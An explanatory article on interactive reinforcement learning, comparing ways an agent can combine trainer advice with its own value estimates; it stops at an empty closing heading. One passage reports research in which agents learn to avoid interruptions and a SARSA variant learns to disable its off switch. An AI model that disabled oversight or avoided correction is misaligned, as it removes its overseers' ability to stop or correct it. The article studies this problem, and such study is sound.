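# When a learning agent should follow human guidance and when it should trust its own estimates

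## A learner with two sources of information

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible over time. In the standard form, the agent's only source of information is the rewards its own actions bring. Interactive reinforcement learning adds a person, the trainer, who watches the agent and comments, recommends actions, gives orders or takes the controls. As early as 1959, John McCarthy described an "Advice Taker", a program that could learn from what people told it (Najar and Chetouani, 2020, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*).

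The trainer's guidance and the agent's own estimates often favor the same action. When they disagree, the designer needs a rule for how much weight to give each. Deference here means letting guidance change or replace the action the agent would have chosen from its own estimates.

### Learning from reward

At each step the agent is in some state (a robot's position in a maze, say), picks an action, receives a number as reward and lands in a new state. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An action that pays nothing now may lead somewhere good, so immediate reward is a poor guide by itself. Many algorithms therefore keep an action value, or Q-value, for each pair of a state *s* and an action *a*: an estimate of the long-run reward from taking *a* in *s*. Q-learning, the best known of these algorithms, corrects the estimate after every step:

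$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here *r* is the reward just received and *s′* is the new state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate α is the fraction of the error that one step corrects. Suppose the agent values "right" at 4, takes it, gets no reward, and arrives in a state whose best action is valued at 10. With γ = 0.9, this step implies a value of 9 for "right", and with α = 0.1 the estimate moves from 4 to 4.5. The effect of a distant reward spreads back through the table one visit at a time, which is a large part of why an agent that starts with no knowledge needs so many trials.

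The agent also has to explore, because if it always took the action with the highest current value, it might never discover that another was better. A common rule is to take the highest-valued action most of the time and a random one with a small probability. Exploration is slow, and outside a simulator it can be dangerous, since a robot trying random actions could fall down a flight of stairs.

### What a trainer can send

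Najar and Chetouani sort advice by whether it concerns the past or the future. Approval and disapproval judge an action the agent has already taken. They are easy to give, but disapproval leaves the agent to find the right action for itself. A recommendation names that action in advance. An order can have the same content as a recommendation, but differs in what the trainer expects to happen next. Najar and Chetouani point out that the agent remains free to carry out either one or not.

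During a takeover, the agent can't choose whether to follow the person, because the person is driving. The choice returns when the agent learns from the correction, which it can either copy or treat as a hint about where to look. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) model a takeover as a gate that determines when the person steps in and a human policy that determines what the person then does. They recorded eight participants supervising a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks. Participants tended to step in when progress had stalled for a while, and much less in response to a single bad action. Their corrections scored lower than the actions of a reference policy that the researchers had trained on the same task.

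Teegavarapu and colleagues think part of the mismatch arose because the robot and the trainer had often settled on different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. The robot's final policy and the human corrections both succeeded roughly 70 to 80% of the time, so a disagreement between trainer and agent does not prove that either is wrong.

People can also use a signal differently from how the designer assumed they would. Najar and Chetouani report experiments by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal in which people who could only approve or disapprove used the same signal to guide what the agent did next. An agent that treats such a signal as feedback on its last action will learn the wrong thing.

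### Reliability, competence and confidence

How much an agent should rely on guidance depends first on how reliable the trainer is. In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues measure this reliability as consistency, C, the probability that a "right" or "wrong" label agrees with the optimal policy. At C = 1 every label is correct, and at C = 0.5 the labels carry no information. A separate parameter, L, is the probability that the trainer comments at all. Researchers still simulate trainers this way. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, a 2026 paper, uses two advisors that each speak half the time, one always correct and the other correct in 90% of cases.

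Griffith and colleagues assume that the human knows the right answer and that mistakes come from noise on the way to the agent. Real trainers can also be wrong about the task itself, more so in some states than in others, but their partial knowledge can still be very useful. In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) consider a human whose estimate of every action value is within some margin *m* of the truth. If this person blocks only actions that look more than 2*m* worse than the best-looking one, the truly best action always stays available, and any remaining action is at most 4*m* worse than it.

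The agent's competence is how often, or how nearly, its own choice is the best one. Competence normally grows with training and varies from state to state. Measuring it directly while the agent is still learning would require knowing the best action, so a designer may use the agent's confidence instead, meaning how strongly its estimates favour one action over the others. This is safe only if the confidence is calibrated, so that choices held at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Griffith and colleagues had this problem with their own learner, an algorithm that tracks the uncertainty of each action value. It converged too quickly, and they had to tune an extra exploration parameter by hand. They also warn in a footnote that consistency differs from anyone's confidence that the feedback is correct. This applies to trainers as much as to agents, so an emphatic trainer may have a C of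 0.6.

The rest of the discussion uses a small example. An agent reaches a junction with two actions, left and right, one of which is better. From its own experience, it estimates a probability of 0.3 that left is better and 0.7 that right is better. It explores by going left, and the trainer approves. The agent then reaches the same junction again.

The example doesn't give enough information to decide which way the agent should go. The estimate of 0.3 may rest on a thousand visits or on three, and we don't know how often this trainer's approvals are correct. Advise, the algorithm that Griffith and colleagues propose, turns such a conflict into a single set of probabilities, but it needs a value for C, the probability that the trainer's feedback is correct.

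### Who defines success

The word "better" in the example also hides an ambiguity, and researchers who write about deference have two different problems in mind.

Sometimes a reward signal defines success, and the human only helps the agent achieve it. Knox and Stone's earlier framework, TAMER, trains an agent on human approval and disapproval alone. Such agents typically learned faster than agents trained on the task's own reward, but levelled off at lower performance. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone therefore combined the two signals. In their combined approach, only the task's reward specifies optimal behaviour, while the model of human approval "provides guidance but not an objective". In Abel and colleagues' setup, too, the human's role is to raise the total reward that the agent collects from its environment.

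In the other problem, the human is the authority on what counts as success. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) describes a human and a robot that share a goal whose parameters only the human knows. The robot must infer the goal from the human's orders alone. There are good practical reasons to pose the problem this way. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) explains that writing down a valid reward function is often as hard as solving the task, and that in matters of taste a true one may not exist. For example, a household robot that has to put things where its owners like them can learn only from the owners whether it has succeeded.

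The best amount of deference can differ between the two cases because the agent's own experience provides a different kind of evidence in each. In the junction example, if a reward defines success, the agent can check the trainer's guidance by trying both directions often enough and comparing the rewards. A mistaken approval then slows learning, but it need not spoil the final policy as long as the agent keeps exploring and the approval's influence fades. Guidance is most useful early on, when the agent has little other information, and deference can in principle fall to zero.

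If the trainer defines success, the agent can't learn which direction is better by walking left and right a thousand times, because it receives no reward to compare. The trainer's approval is itself evidence about the goal. Apart from any assumptions the designer built in, the agent's own estimate can only have come from the same trainer's earlier signals, so an agent that overrules the latest signal is relying largely on the earlier ones. The agent therefore has reason to defer more, and getting better at moving around is not by itself a reason to defer less.

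Even so, an agent should not always defer to humans. Milli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should yield when its owner takes over because the car is going too fast in the snow, but not when a child switches on manual driving by accident. They also prove that if the human sometimes errs, an agent that infers the human's preferences can do better than one that obeys every order.

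### Blending, switching and asking

Whatever weight the guidance deserves, the designer must also choose what to do with it. Blending combines the two opinions into one action. If the influence weight *w* is the trainer's share, a simple blend is

executed action = *w* × (trainer's action) + (1 − *w*) × (agent's action).

Switching gives the whole decision to one side or the other, so *w* is either 0 or 1. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*, a 2019 paper on robots that share control with a human operator, therefore treats switching as a special case of blending.

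For choices like left and right, averaging the trainer's and the agent's probabilities can be equivalent to picking one of them at random to decide. If the trainer's approval counts as a probability of 1 for left and the agent's own probability for left is 0.3, averaging them with equal weight gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. Tossing a fair coin to settle who decides gives the same 0.65. Other ways of combining probabilities, such as multiplying them, are not equivalent to a coin toss. For steering commands, averaging differs from picking one side, because the average of a left turn and a right turn is straight ahead, which neither side proposed and which may lead into a wall.

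In *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), fourteen people helped a pretrained policy control a simulated robot arm. When any human input overrode the policy completely, 65.5% of attempts succeeded. A fixed half-and-half blend of the human and policy commands succeeded 44.0% of the time, the same rate as when people drove the arm without the policy. The researchers suspect that one task lowered the blend's success rate because it required a long movement directly against the policy's commands. The best method, at 75.0%, gave the policy less weight the more its command diverged from the human's.

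Blending a person's commands with the agent's own can also help the agent learn. In *BlenDAgger*, Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026) let the robot keep a share of control while a person corrected it. That share shrank when the person's and robot's commands differed, when the policy was uncertain or when the person pushed harder. On two real-world tasks, policies trained on the blended corrections succeeded at least 30 percentage points more often than policies trained on full takeovers. However, two of the researchers provided those corrections, and the gains were smaller with data from novices.

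Asking is separate from both, because it determines whether the agent gets a second opinion at all. Some systems leave the timing to a person, who watches and steps in. In others, described by Smith and colleagues, the robot queries an expert when it is unsure or in a risky state. Human attention is limited, so the agent can usually ask for only a limited amount of help. *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, a 2025 paper on agents with a fixed allowance of help, argues that an estimate of the chance of success is not enough to decide when to ask, because each request also changes which states the agent will meet later. Once it has an answer, the agent must still decide whether to follow it. If the agent at the junction asks and is told "left", it still has to choose between the trainer's advice and its own conflicting estimate of 0.3.

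### Always following and never following

The simplest rules do not weigh human guidance against the agent's own estimates. Abel and colleagues write them as two very short programs, one with the human in control and one with the agent in control.

An agent that always follows its trainer's guidance appears to get the full benefit of the trainer's knowledge from the first step. It also appears to behave in ways the trainer can predict and to avoid experiments the trainer would have forbidden. However, it can never do better than the guidance it receives.

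An agent that never follows human guidance keeps to its own estimates and mostly goes right. Bad advice cannot harm it, and if a reward defines success, enough exploration can lead it to the best policy without relying on anyone else's skill. But it may lose a lot of reward while exploring. Abel and colleagues modified a simple ball-catching game so that moving the paddle too fast brought a large penalty, and let a program standing in for the human block those moves. By the end of training, after 400,000 actions, an agent without this protection performed almost as well as the protected one, but its total return over training was around five times worse. If the human defines success, an agent that ignores the human cannot find out what it should aim for.

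Zhou and colleagues also compared the policy alone, people alone, and three ways of combining them on a real robot arm, with thirteen of their participants. The policy alone succeeded in 8.3% of attempts, the people alone in 34.5%, and the combinations in 64.3% to 77.4%. The people used a gamepad and saw the scene only through a webcam, which probably lowered their success rate when they worked alone. In the combined modes, they actively controlled the arm less than half of the time.

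## Where advice enters: the reward, the value estimates or the choice of action

When the trainer at the junction approves of going left, the designer can count that approval as extra reward, use it to raise the agent's estimate of the value of going left, or use it only to change which way the agent goes next. Knox and Stone tested all three in 2012 and found that some worked better than others.

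In their main experiments, a human trainer finishes giving feedback before reinforcement learning starts. The trainer watches an agent and presses one button to approve and another to disapprove. TAMER uses these signals to build a model, Ĥ(*s*, *a*), that predicts how much the trainer would approve of action *a* in state *s*, including in states where the trainer gave no feedback. The model then stays fixed while the agent learns from the task's own reward.

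The agent learns with SARSA(λ), a relative of Q-learning. Where Q-learning's update uses the best action in the next state, SARSA's uses the action *a′* that the agent actually takes there:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

The λ stands for an addition that passes each correction back to recently visited states as well.

### Four ways to use the same approval

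Knox and Stone compare four techniques. Each has an influence weight *w*, which they write as β.

- **Reward shaping** adds the predicted approval to the reward: R′(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) + *w* × Ĥ(*s*, *a*).
- **Q augmentation** adds it to the action value, Q′(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) + *w* × Ĥ(*s*, *a*), both when the agent chooses an action and when it updates its values.
- **Action biasing** uses the same sum, but only when the agent chooses an action.
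- **Control sharing** makes the agent take the action with the highest Ĥ with probability min(*w*, 1). Otherwise the agent chooses as usual.

The weight shrinks after every episode (one complete attempt at the task), except in Q augmentation, where it stays constant.

Suppose that each direction at the junction leads straight to an exit, that the reward is 4 for left and 5 for right, and that the agent has already learned both values. The trainer wrongly prefers left, so Ĥ is 1 for left and 0 for right. Let *w* be 2 and the learning rate 0.1.

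With reward shaping, the agent keeps going right at first, because it still values left at 4 and right at 5. But each time it explores left, it records a reward of 6 instead of 4. If *w* stays at 2, the value of left passes 5 after seven such visits, and the agent then prefers the worse direction.

With Q augmentation, the agent compares 4 + 2 with 5 and goes left at once. The reward is only 4, not the 6 the agent computed, so the update lowers the stored value. After seven visits the sum has dropped below 5 and the agent turns right again. The advice no longer changes the agent's choice, but the stored value for left is now about 3 and approaching 2, so it no longer estimates the reward for going left.

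Action biasing also sends the agent left at once, since 6 is more than 5, but the stored values stay at 4 and 5. The agent therefore goes right again as soon as *w* falls below 1. That takes 35 episodes if the weight is multiplied by 0.98 after each one, as in Knox and Stone (2010), *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*.

Under control sharing, the agent always goes left at a weight of 2. At a weight of 0.5, it follows the trainer's model half the time and otherwise goes right, however strongly the model or the agent's own values favour one action. The stored values again stay at 4 and 5.

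A trainer can be right. If left actually gave a reward of 8 and the agent had not yet discovered this, Q augmentation, action biasing and control sharing at *w* = 2 would all send it left immediately. Reward shaping would not help until the agent tried left on its own.

### Results on two tasks

In the mountain car task, a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough momentum to climb one, and the agent receives a reward of -1 for each time step. Knox and Stone tested each technique in at least 40 runs of 500 episodes, with models of two trainers chosen from 19 participants in earlier work. One trainer's model had performed near the middle of the group and the other's had performed best. In cart pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and receives a reward of 1 for each step that the pole stays up. For this task they used 150 episodes and a single model, which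 one of the researchers had trained.

To succeed fully, a technique had to meet four criteria. It had to beat both SARSA(λ) alone, which never followed the trainer, and an agent that always took the action the trainer's model rated highest, and it had to beat each of them in total reward over the run and in reward at the end of it.

Action biasing and control sharing met all four criteria on both tasks. On mountain car, reward shaping and Q augmentation beat SARSA(λ) on both measures, but beat the trainer's model only at the end of the run. On cart pole, Q augmentation met all four criteria but scored significantly lower than action biasing and control sharing. Reward shaping made no significant difference there, even at the best weight Knox and Stone tried. The techniques ranked in the same order for how well they tolerated a badly chosen weight.

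Knox and Stone conclude that a technique does better the more directly it affects the choice of action, and worse the more it affects the update. Q augmentation affects both, and its performance was in between.

The explanation is that reward shaping, which researchers usually present as a way to guide exploration, does so indirectly, by changing the rewards from which the agent estimates its values. Action biasing and control sharing steer the agent toward the actions the trainer recommends but let it learn from the task's unaltered reward. Bad guidance then wastes time but doesn't distort the rewards the agent learns from. In their 2010 paper, Knox and Stone described human feedback as rich in information but flawed, and the task's reward as poor in information but flawless, because it defines the task. Reward shaping adds the two together, which introduces the flaws of human feedback into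 the reward.

This argument depends on the reward defining success. The goal of Thomaz and Breazeal's virtual kitchen agent was to maximise the sum of human and environmental reward. If the designer wants the trainer's approval to be part of the goal, adding it to the reward does not distort the goal.

The 2010 experiments tested eight techniques, all on mountain car. Giving the agent the trainer's predicted approval as an extra input feature made it worse than SARSA(λ) alone. Training the initial action values to match Ĥ helped only a little. SARSA(λ) alone learned best when all values started at 0, which is too optimistic for a task where every step gives a reward of −1. With advice, nearly every technique worked better when the values started low, at about −120. Optimistic values can only fall as the agent tries an action, so an agent that follows advice and takes the trainer's preferred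 actions soon rates them below the ones it has not tried.

Two tasks, one learning algorithm and three trained models are a narrow basis for a general rule. Knox and Stone also reported each technique's results at its best-performing weight, which a designer would not know in advance. Griffith and colleagues later compared Advise with several of the same techniques.

### When shaping rewards create loops

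Reward shaping has another danger in tasks longer than the one-step walks of the junction example, because an agent may be able to collect the same bonus over and over. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, rewarded an agent for cycling towards a goal but did not punish it for cycling away. The agent learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

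Klassen (2016) gives an example of this problem in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Every move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move in the right direction. A step forward therefore earns 2 and a step back earns −1, for a total of 1. Without discounting, an agent that repeats these two steps for long enough collects more reward than it would by reaching the goal. A trainer who approves of every step forward and says nothing about steps back would create the same loop if the designer added those approvals to the reward.

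Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the kind of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which works like height on a map. The bonus for moving from *s* to *s′* is the discounted change in potential:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In Klassen's example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the way give the agent 3 extra reward for a step forward and take 3 away for a step back. Going forward and back therefore gives a total reward of −2, the same as without the bonus.

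To see why this works in general, add up the discounted bonuses along any path *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The total bonus depends only on where the agent starts, so its actions cannot change it. The optimal value of every action in a state *s* drops by the same Φ(*s*), so the best action stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, no other kind of bonus guarantees this.

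A bonus of this kind has the same effect as changing the agent's initial value estimates, so experience can overwrite the advice. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared a Q-learning agent that receives the bonuses with one that receives none but starts with Φ(*s*) added to its action values. Given the same experiences, both agents make identical updates, and under the usual rules for choosing actions they behave identically.

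The guarantee covers the agent's final policy, but not how long the agent takes to learn it. Wiewiora warns that initial values below the true ones can make the search for a goal exponentially long. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the benefit of shaping depends on the agent's initial values and the task's rewards.

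Human advice is also hard to express as a potential, because trainers mostly judge actions, while Φ assigns values to states. One of the eight techniques from 2010 used the highest predicted approval in each state as that state's potential, and it had less effect than any of the others. Knox and Stone took this to suggest that approval indicates which action is better in a given state, but little about which states are better.

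A potential can also depend on the action. The optimal values of different actions then drop by different amounts, so the agent has to add Φ(*s*, *a*) back when it chooses an action. An earlier method, dynamic potential-based advice, learned such a potential from arbitrary advice but omitted this step. The justification was that the potential started at zero. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) showed that this reasoning was wrong and that bad advice could permanently leave the agent with a worse policy. When they corrected the error, good advice no longer sped up learning.

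Behboudian and colleagues replaced it with a method that keeps the advice in a separate table of values. The agent adds these to its own values only when it chooses an action, with a weight that decays to zero. Their agents learned faster from good advice and still reached the optimal policy after misleading advice. The method is very close to action biasing, although they arrived at it from the theory of reward shaping. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that, because the weight decays on a fixed schedule, the agent can follow bad advice for too long and good advice not long enough.

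### What an override does to the learned values

Advice can affect the agent's value estimates even when it is kept out of the reward and the update formula. SARSA's update uses the next action the agent takes, even if the trainer chose it. This matters most when the trainer can force an action.

*Directed Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two states. In the first, the agent can take a reward of 1 or move on to the second state for no reward. In the second, one action gives a reward of 10 and the other a reward of −10. Without advice, the agent should move on and collect the 10. But if a mistaken trainer always forces the action that gives −10, the best the agent can do is take the 1 instead of moving on.

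Without discounting, Q-learning gives "move on" a value of 10, because its update uses the value of the best action in the second state, even if the trainer forces a different one. The agent therefore keeps moving on and losing 10. SARSA's update uses the action that the trainer forces, so it values "move on" at −10 and the agent takes the 1. With policy gradient methods, the agent also learns to take the 1. These methods directly increase the probability of actions that are followed by a high total reward, and here the total is 1 for taking the 1 and −10 for moving on.

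The Q-learning result implicitly requires the agent to have collected the reward of 10 at least once, either before the trainer began giving orders or while the trainer was absent. If the trainer had forced the bad action from the first visit onward, the agent's estimate for the good action would still be the initial value the designer chose.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) defines two versions of SARSA. One updates with the action that was carried out, as in the example above. The other draws the next action for the update from the agent's own policy, even if a supervisor then replaces it. This second version learns the same values as Q-learning and ignores overrides just as completely. The difference in how Q-learning and the first version respond to overrides therefore can't be explained by the standard distinction that Q-learning learns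 about the best policy while following another, whereas SARSA learns about the policy it follows.

A designer may want an agent to ignore overrides, even though doing so looks foolish in Plisnier and colleagues' example. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then shuts the robot down and carries it inside, which gives it a reward of 0. These interruptions lower the average reward for outdoor work to 0.5, so a robot that takes them into account learns to stay inside, although the person only meant to keep it dry. Orseau and Armstrong prove that a Q-learning agent learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again, provided it still gets to try every action often enough.

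An agent that learns to avoid harmful interference with its actions will, by the same mechanism, learn to avoid useful supervision. Langlois and Everitt trained agents on two small grid tasks. In one, a supervisor could stop the agent unless it first disabled its off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky on the path gave a small reward but made most of the agent's later moves random. Q-learning left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while the version of SARSA that learns from the executed actions avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch.

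Plisnier and colleagues' Directed Policy Gradient makes advice part of the policy, so that the agent can take account of orders and learn from them. Ordinary policy gradient methods assume that the agent's own policy chose every action, and the researchers found that even PPO, an advanced version, broke down when a few actions were overridden. Their method multiplies the action probabilities from the agent's neural network by the trainer's, rescales the result and picks an action from it. Training adjusts the network through this combined policy. An order gives one action a trainer probability of 1 and the rest 0. When the trainer gives no advice, all actions get the same trainer probability, which leaves the agent's own probabilities unchanged.

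The same design can resist bad advice if the trainer suggests actions rather than ordering them. Suppose a trainer puts a probability of 0.99 on the wrong one of two actions, and a SARSA agent that has learned the right one still explores the wrong one with a probability of 0.001. After the trainer's and agent's probabilities are multiplied and rescaled, the agent takes the wrong action about 9% of the time. A policy gradient agent can reduce its own probability for that action to zero, which makes the product zero, so it never takes the action.

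Plisnier and colleagues tested the method in a large grid of five rooms, with a program in place of the trainer. Over 1,000 episodes, the program either told the agent what to do on 5% of its decisions or, equally often, punished wrong choices with a reward of −5. The agent that received advice did much better from early on. The punishments made no detectable difference at first and helped slightly towards the end. However, they were not potential-based, so the experiment compared advice with a simple form of reward shaping.

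### When the trainer leaves

Many trainers are present only during training. For instance, a safety driver may grab the wheel of a test car, but the finished car will have no safety driver. How the agent acts without its trainer depends on whether the advice entered through the reward, the value estimates or the choice of action.

At the junction, an agent trained by reward shaping may value left at nearly 6 when the bonus stops. It then needs about seven more walks to the left, without the bonus, before it prefers right again. An agent trained by action biasing already has the correct values and goes right immediately. In Plisnier and colleagues' two-state example, the Q-learning agent that kept losing 10 under the mistaken trainer starts collecting 10 as soon as the trainer is gone. The SARSA agent keeps taking the 1 until exploration leads it back to the second state and corrects its values.

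SARSA can also err in the other direction. If a safety driver always steers the car back from the edge of the road, the values SARSA learns for driving near the edge include the rescue. Those values are accurate if the driver will still be there after training, but too high if not. Langlois and Everitt therefore recommend that a policy not learn to rely on interventions that will stop when training ends.

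Plisnier and colleagues also tested what happens when help stops abruptly. One agent received 700 pieces of advice and another received 10,000 punishments. After the punishments ended, the punished agent's performance dipped slightly and then levelled off. The advised agent eventually caught up and did marginally better, with less than a tenth of the human input.

With any of these methods, the agent learns nothing about an action that the trainer has never let it carry out. Its value for that action is still a guess when the trainer leaves, and if the guess is too high, the agent will try the action. Langlois and Everitt note that ordinary random exploration does not solve this, because the supervisor can replace the random actions too. Orseau and Armstrong avoid the problem in their proofs by letting the agent ignore some interruptions during training, less and less often over time. Few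 trainers would accept that for a robot at the top of a flight of stairs, so the designer would have to provide the experience in a simulator or keep the action blocked.

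## Multiplying the two policies together

Action biasing and control sharing keep the trainer's advice out of the learned values, but the designer must still choose an influence weight by hand. Griffith and colleagues designed Advise so that the weight follows from how many labels the trainer has given and how often such labels are correct. They treat each label as evidence about which action is best and never convert it into an amount of reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of reward shaping, describes the central theoretical contribution of this line of research as the recognition that human feedback is not a reward.

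### From labels to a feedback policy

At the junction, where right is also a direction, it is clearer to call the trainer's "right" and "wrong" labels approvals and disapprovals.

Suppose the trainer has approved of an action *u* times and disapproved of it *v* times in the same state. If the action is the best one, each approval is correct, which has probability C, and each disapproval is a mistake, which has probability 1 − C, so the probability of the whole record is proportional to C^*u*(1 − C)^*v*. If the action is not the best one, the approvals are the mistakes, and the probability is proportional to C^*v*(1 − C)^*u*.

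Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, compares these two numbers. If the action was as likely to be good as bad before any labels arrived, the probability that it is good is now

$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = u - v$$

Only the difference Δ matters, so eleven approvals and ten disapprovals count the same as one approval.

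This formula treats each action separately. Griffith and colleagues then add the assumption that the trainer has exactly one best action in mind for each state, which makes an approval of left also evidence against right. For action *a* to be the best, its own labels must fit a good action and the labels of all the other actions must fit bad ones. The feedback policy is therefore

$$\pi_F(s,a) \propto C^{\Delta_{s,a}}\,(1-C)^{\sum_{j \neq a}\Delta_{s,j}}$$

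The sign ∝ means "proportional to": the agent computes this number for every action and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Dividing all the numbers by the same factor makes no difference after rescaling, and the right factor leaves something simpler:

$$\pi_F(s,a) \propto \left(\frac{C}{1-C}\right)^{\Delta_{s,a}}$$

At C = 0.8, each net approval makes an action four times as likely relative to the others.

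### Adding up the evidence

The agent also has its own policy, π_R, which in Advise has to be the probability that each action is the best one, judging by the rewards so far. Advise multiplies the two policies action by action and rescales:

$$\pi(s,a) \propto \pi_R(s,a) \times \pi_F(s,a)$$

This way of combining two distributions is called a product of experts. With two actions, it becomes a sum if we write the probabilities as odds and take logarithms. (A probability of 0.3 for left means odds of 3 to 7.) Let *n* be the net number of labels in favour of left, counting a disapproval of right as an approval of left. Then

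$$\log\frac{\pi(\text{left})}{\pi(\text{right})} = \log\frac{\pi_R(\text{left})}{\pi_R(\text{right})} + n\,\log\frac{C}{1-C}$$

The first term is the agent's own evidence and the second is the trainer's. Each label has a weight of log(C/(1 − C)), which corresponds to the influence weight *w*.

At the junction, the agent's odds for left are 3 to 7. One approval from a trainer with C = 0.8 multiplies them by 4, which gives 12 to 7, or a probability of about 0.63. Three approvals multiply the odds by 64 and raise the probability to about 0.96. If C is only 0.55, one approval multiplies the odds by 11/9 and raises the probability from 0.30 to about 0.34. The agent would need five such approvals for the probability of left to exceed one half.

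At C = 0.7, a single approval leaves the agent undecided, as it should, because a trainer who is correct 70% of the time has contradicted an agent that is 70% sure. At C = 0.5, the weight is log 1, which is zero, so the labels have no effect. Below 0.5, the weight is negative, so an approval of left from a trainer with C = 0.2 lowers the probability of left to about 0.10. The agent can learn as much from a trainer who is usually wrong as from one who is usually right, provided it knows which kind it has.

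The agent's own policy, π_R, depends on its experience. Griffith and colleagues use Bayesian Q-learning, which stores a probability distribution for each action value instead of a single number. To find π_R, the agent draws many samples from each distribution and counts how often each action has the highest value. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) uses a simpler version for ordinary Q-learning. It treats each action value as a normal distribution around the current estimate, with a standard deviation that shrinks with the square root of the number of visits.

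In the junction example, how much the agent defers to the trainer depends on how many visits its estimates rest on. Suppose the agent values left at 4 and right at 5 after trying each three times, and that a single visit has a standard deviation of 2.35. The probability that left is better is then about 0.30. If the agent has the same two estimates after thirty visits each, the probability is about 0.05, and one approval of left at C = 0.8 raises it only to 0.17. The trainer's label has the same weight in both cases, but the agent's own evidence grows with experience, so it defers less over time without needing a schedule to reduce the trainer's influence.

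A reviewer for NIPS, the machine learning conference that published Advise, objected that multiplication gives both policies equal weight even if one is less reliable. Griffith and colleagues replied that the probabilities already reflect each policy's reliability. If C is close to one half, the feedback policy is nearly flat, and multiplying by it leaves the agent's policy almost unchanged. The reply is correct as long as both sets of probabilities are accurate, which is hard for an agent to achieve while it is still learning.

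### When trainer and agent make the same mistake

Multiplying correctly combines two pieces of evidence only if they are conditionally independent. For the junction, this means that once we know which direction is better, we learn nothing more about what the agent has experienced from the trainer's label. The label and the agent's experience will still tend to agree, because both depend on which direction is better, but their errors must be unrelated.

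Erskine and colleagues write out the full rule:

$$P(\text{best} \mid \text{labels, experience}) \propto \frac{P(\text{best} \mid \text{labels}) \times P(\text{best} \mid \text{experience})}{P(\text{best})}$$

The denominator is the probability that the action was the best one before there was any evidence. If all actions start out equally likely to be best, this term cancels in the rescaling, so Advise can leave it out. Otherwise, leaving it out counts the starting assumption twice. Suppose the designer builds into both policies the assumption that left is the better way at only one junction in five. Before any labels or rewards, each policy gives left a probability of 0.2, so the combined probability should also be 0.2. Multiplying the policies and rescaling gives about 0.06 instead. Dividing by the starting probabilities before rescaling restores the 0.2.

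Shared evidence causes the same problem. Suppose the trainer knows about the junction only from the agent's first few walks, and both conclude with 70% confidence that right is better. Multiplying the two policies raises that to 84%, because the agent has in effect counted the same walks twice. If a dirty camera lens misled both of them, they would agree on the wrong direction, and multiplying would make the agent more confident in it. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* gives a way to allow for such overlap when the distributions are normal, and finds that the combined result is quite sensitive to it.

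A single trainer's labels may not be independent either. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) concede in a footnote in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* that a person who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again. In the extreme case, a trainer is correct in 80% of states but always gives the same answer in any one state. Ten approvals of left then contain no more information than one, so the odds should be 12 to 7. Advise computes odds of more than 400,000 to 1, and in a fifth of all states those odds would favor the wrong action.

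Griffith and colleagues argue that with enough labels, and any C other than 0.5, the agent will choose the optimal action with probability 1. For example, a hundred labels at C = 0.55 should include, on average, ten more correct labels than incorrect ones, which gives odds of about 7 to 1. But this relies on mistakes cancelling out as labels accumulate. If a trainer keeps making the same mistake, each label makes the agent's belief worse.

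Another NIPS reviewer pointed out that expert trainers are inconsistent on purpose. To teach a rat to pull a chain, you first reward it for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Griffith and colleagues answered that the early approvals would guide exploration, and that the agent's own learned policy would take over once the approvals stopped. However, the counts in Advise never fade, so the learned policy takes over only when the agent's own rewards provide enough evidence to outweigh the old approvals.

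### Overconfidence and vetoes

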